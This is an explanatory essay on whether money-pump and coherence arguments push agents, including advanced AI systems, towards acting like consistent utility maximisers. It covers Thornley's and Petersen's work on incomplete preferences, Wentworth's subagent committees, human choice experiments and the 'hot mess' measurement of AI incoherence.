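|---|---|---|
| (start) | mushroom | $10.00 |
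| Pineapple for mushroom, at a price of 1 cent | pineapple | $9.99 |
| Onion for pineapple, free | onion | $9.99 |
| Mushroom for onion, free | mushroom | $9.99 |

Every swap gives her a topping she prefers, but each round leaves her with the slice she started with and one cent less. After 1,000 rounds she has no money left. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a similar example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

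Yudkowsky calls such behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The woman could have refused all three offers and kept her cent.

In another of his examples, Alice has no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3.

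Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent does as well as possible at getting what it wants, we can describe it as giving everything a consistent relative value. He does not claim that the agent has these values in its head. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a limited budget. Suppose the administrator accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every project that costs more than $600,000. His choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a price.

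Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to notice, so that it appears to have a consistent ranking. On the behavioural reading, a utility function would then accurately describe everything we could observe.

### When the pump fails

If the woman knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. If she accepts the onion slice, she will then swap it for mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she keeps the pineapple. She has paid one cent for a slice she likes better than her first, which is no loss by her own standards.

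Foresight does not protect her from every trader. In 2020 Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on agents who foresee it. In a pizza version, the trader first offers her an onion slice for one cent. If she declines, he offers pineapple for free, and if she declines that too, she can choose between free mushroom and free onion. She knows she would choose mushroom at the end, so she would accept the pineapple before that. Her first decision is therefore between onion for a cent and pineapple for free, and she pays the cent. She could have had the onion for free by declining both offers, but she would have had to stick to a plan of choosing onion at the end even though she prefers mushroom.

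Even when foresight saves her money, it doesn't make her easier to describe with one utility function. In the first sequence she refuses to swap pineapple for onion, but she would accept that swap if it were the only offer, so no utility function over toppings can fit both responses.

A money pump also needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and keeps making the right offers in the right order, and often there is no such trader. A diner who loses a cent this way once a year has little reason to change, but a firm that makes the same mistake a million times a day loses $10,000 daily and will probably either correct it or go out of business. We should therefore expect professional traders to be more consistent than diners.

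An apparent money pump may also be harmless. The hungry woman paid a fee to enjoy a second meal, and a traveller who flies to Paris and back pays two fares. Grace gives the traveller example but still argues that the money-pump arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's because other forces may be stronger. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the force acts only on creatures whose choices could thwart their own preferences. An animal that only follows rules about hawks and food might have no such preferences.

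The force also doesn't determine which utility function the agent will end up with. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would stop the woman from paying to go in a circle. If she notices her losses and reflects on them, she learns that she should change at least one preference, but not which one. An observer can't predict her new ranking from the pump either. Where food appears and disappears, natural selection can favour an animal whose choices form a cycle, so competition does not always push towards consistency over the options as described.

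### Gaps that cost nothing

The woman's preferences form a cycle, but a ranking can also fail by having gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that agents whose preferences have gaps need not lose anything. He first checks the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them establishes it.

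Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and it does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. For example, someone who thinks heads has a 60 percent chance and tails a 70 percent chance will pay $1.30 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

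Examples like Alice's show only that certain trades are wasteful. An agent that declines to compare apples with oranges can avoid those trades without having an exchange rate. This objection applies even though, as some readers point out in Yudkowsky's defense, his essay does not rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Another money pump exploits gaps in an agent's preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg and $10, and cannot rank either the egg alone or the egg plus $10 against her long-lost wedding album. A trader offers her the album for the egg and the money, and she accepts. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she accepts again, which leaves her with the egg but without the $10.

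Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force her to accept both offers. She can follow a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with $10, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has none between the album and the egg. Thornley proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards.

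So an agent can avoid every pump of this kind and still have no utility function. The woman might well give up the album for the egg alone on a day when she has turned nothing down. Whether she accepts that swap depends on what she has rejected, and a function over the egg and the album doesn't include that.

Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to conclude that rationality *requires* agents to meet each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Thornley asks instead whether advanced AI systems will in fact meet them. He also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. As they stand, those arguments do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

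### A committee with vetoes

An agent with gaps in its preferences can be a group rather than a single person following a policy. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a committee of two that accepts a trade only if neither member loses by it. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni lover | Utility for the mushroom lover |
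|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and a pepperoni or mushroom pizza for one with both toppings. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because a different member vetoes each swap. No series of trades leaves either member worse off. So if both members also care about the committee's money, a trader cannot money-pump the committee, meaning lead it through trades that end with the same pizza and less cash.

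But the committee has no single utility function. If it refuses to swap pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, a utility function would have to give both pizzas the same number. Adding a few olives, which both members like a little, to the mushroom pizza should then make it rank above pepperoni, but the pepperoni lover still vetoes the swap.

A utility function can assign 2 to mushroom and 1 to pepperoni, or the reverse, and still match every trade the committee accepts. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. It correctly predicts the committee's choice whenever the committee has a preference, but it also wrongly predicts trades where the committee has none. He shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options, though it may need many members.

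Markets are Wentworth's main real-world example. Traders exchange goods only when each expects to gain, and what the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among them. Two markets with the same prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer. Wentworth also conjectures that people are closer to committees than to single maximisers. The foraging animal from an earlier section is a reason for caution about this conjecture, because neither of its drives has a veto, and enough hunger outweighs its fear.

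A committee that considers only one trade at a time can miss gains even though it never loses. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows that a trader will offer to swap it for a pepperoni pizza, and then swap that for one with mushrooms and olives. Both members would be better off after the two trades, but the mushroom lover would be worse off after the first, so she vetoes it.

Sami Petersen distinguishes these two problems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. More strictly, it is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss *or* passes up a sure gain. Petersen proposes a rule for agents with gaps, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and derives conditions under which they avoid both problems. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades, so the committee could plan to accept the pepperoni in order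 to get the olives. The rule's name recalls Strong Maximality, a choice rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they avoid cycles that contain a strict preference.

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with convincing him that the members would do better by agreeing to behave like one maximiser. Their example uses their own supposed tastes:

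| Pizza | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If each gives up his veto, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

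Giving up both vetoes may leave one of them worse off. Suppose they expect 10 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and 40 to change anchovy to pepperoni. David would gain 2 × 10 = 20 from the first group and lose 1 × 40 = 40 from the second. So John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and each man gains 10.

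Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument is not rigorous. It assumes that both members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. It also requires them to keep the contract. Two people can sign a contract, but it is less clear how a woman could bind herself in the morning to act against her evening preferences.

Critics object that the gains come from dropping a short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent could also drop it by planning ahead, as Petersen proposes, without filling the gaps in its preferences. Supporters of complete preferences answer that an equally capable agent with one utility function would often be simpler. This could persuade a designer to build such an agent, but an agent that already plans well would still be under no pressure to change.

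### Practice and trading experience

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested whether people become more consistent with practice alone. They asked 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn to choose among seven lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. The lotteries appeared in 15 menus of two, three or four. Each person saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions with no feedback in between. The first 15 decisions and the last 15 used the same menus in the same order.

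At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid out the chosen lottery. Participants could answer "I'm not choosing now", but if that decision was drawn, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 0.50. The recorded preferences could therefore be incomplete, unlike in experiments that force a choice.

| | First 15 decisions | Last 15 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A strict ranking fits every decision | 34% | 57.5% |
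| A strict ranking fits all but at most one | 56% | 78.5% |
| Expected utility fits every decision | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated the Chernoff condition | 62% | 33% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Declined to choose at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Repetition clearly made people's choices more consistent. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, since at most 2.5 percent of simulated random choosers fitted a strict ranking with no more than one exception. But one strict ranking fitted all 75 decisions for only 11 percent of people. Many of those who were consistent in the last round had chosen differently earlier, so a utility function fitted to their first answers would have described them less accurately as they became more consistent.

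The share rises to 26 percent if people can be indifferent between some lotteries, because choosing one today and another tomorrow is then consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou required each person's indifferences to agree across menus. But someone who alternates between two lotteries may be unable to compare them, and the analysis would still count her as indifferent if her other choices fit that reading.

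Nobody exploited these people or told them about their mistakes, so losses can't explain the improvement. They may have worked out what they wanted, or settled on a simple rule such as preferring the safer lottery. A simple rule would fit the faster answers, and of the 53 people whose choices fitted expected utility throughout, 52 were averse to risk. People who became consistent also scored higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who didn't.

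Among people who violated transitivity over the whole experiment, none had a strict cycle, in which a person always chooses P over Q, Q over R and R over P. The woman with the pizza may therefore be a rare case, although these lotteries, unlike Tversky's, were not designed to produce cycles. Practice did not reduce the share of people who declined to choose. The pair of lotteries they declined most often, in 192 of 1,540 cases, had awkward probabilities such as 62.5 percent, and 20 people declined it all five times. Some may have had a gap in their ranking, while others may have thought the prizes too small to be worth the effort.

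Trading experience may do more than laboratory practice to make people's choices consistent. Emily wouldn't swap her new red mug for an equally attractive blue one, even with a pound added, because she already owned the red one. The economist John List looked for this effect of ownership among collectors of sports memorabilia. In a study published in 2003, he randomly gave people at a trading-card show one of two items of similar value, then let them swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with nearly half of the dealers.

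List also tested whether people who don't mind parting with things are more likely to become dealers, and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In a second study, from 2004, experienced traders also showed little effect of ownership with mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not trade for a living. This is some evidence that the habit carries over to new goods. But List's dealers had learned to ignore only one feature of the context, ownership, and having one ranking for every occasion would require much more.

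### More capable AI systems and the "hot mess"

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and that a single goal describes them less well. This "hot mess" theory conflicts with the expectation that, if losses push agents towards consistency, the most capable agents should be the most consistent. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group to rank them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. These rankings are only impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in celebrities and large companies because they know more about their behaviour.

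Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three models each give two answers equally often:

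| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 12 and 16 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 10 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The third model is the most accurate and the most incoherent. Its answers scatter less than the second model's, but its bias is so small that scatter makes up a larger share of its error.

This measure differs from intransitivity. No utility function represents the choices of a model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but its choices have no variance, so its incoherence is zero if those choices are wrong. The café regular with one ranking and some random error would score above zero, although a single utility function plus noise describes her exactly. The measure also requires an external standard for the correct answer. A model whose preferences were perfectly consistent but not what its developers intended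 would have a large bias and no incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. On science questions and programming tasks, attempts longer than the median had much higher incoherence than shorter ones but almost the same accuracy.

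Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the minimum, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

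These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, because a model can rank outcomes almost transitively and still give inconsistent answers to the same hard physics problem. But the results count against inferring from a model's transitive preferences that it will reliably pursue one goal through a long task.

Hägele and colleagues did not test why incoherence grows, but they suggest that random deviations add up over many steps unless something corrects them, and that training a system to optimise one fixed goal takes considerable effort. When they averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. Averaging ten attempts would reduce the variance of the third model in the table from 1 to 0.1 and its incoherence from 50 to about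 9 percent. But an agent usually can't average over attempts when its actions are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.
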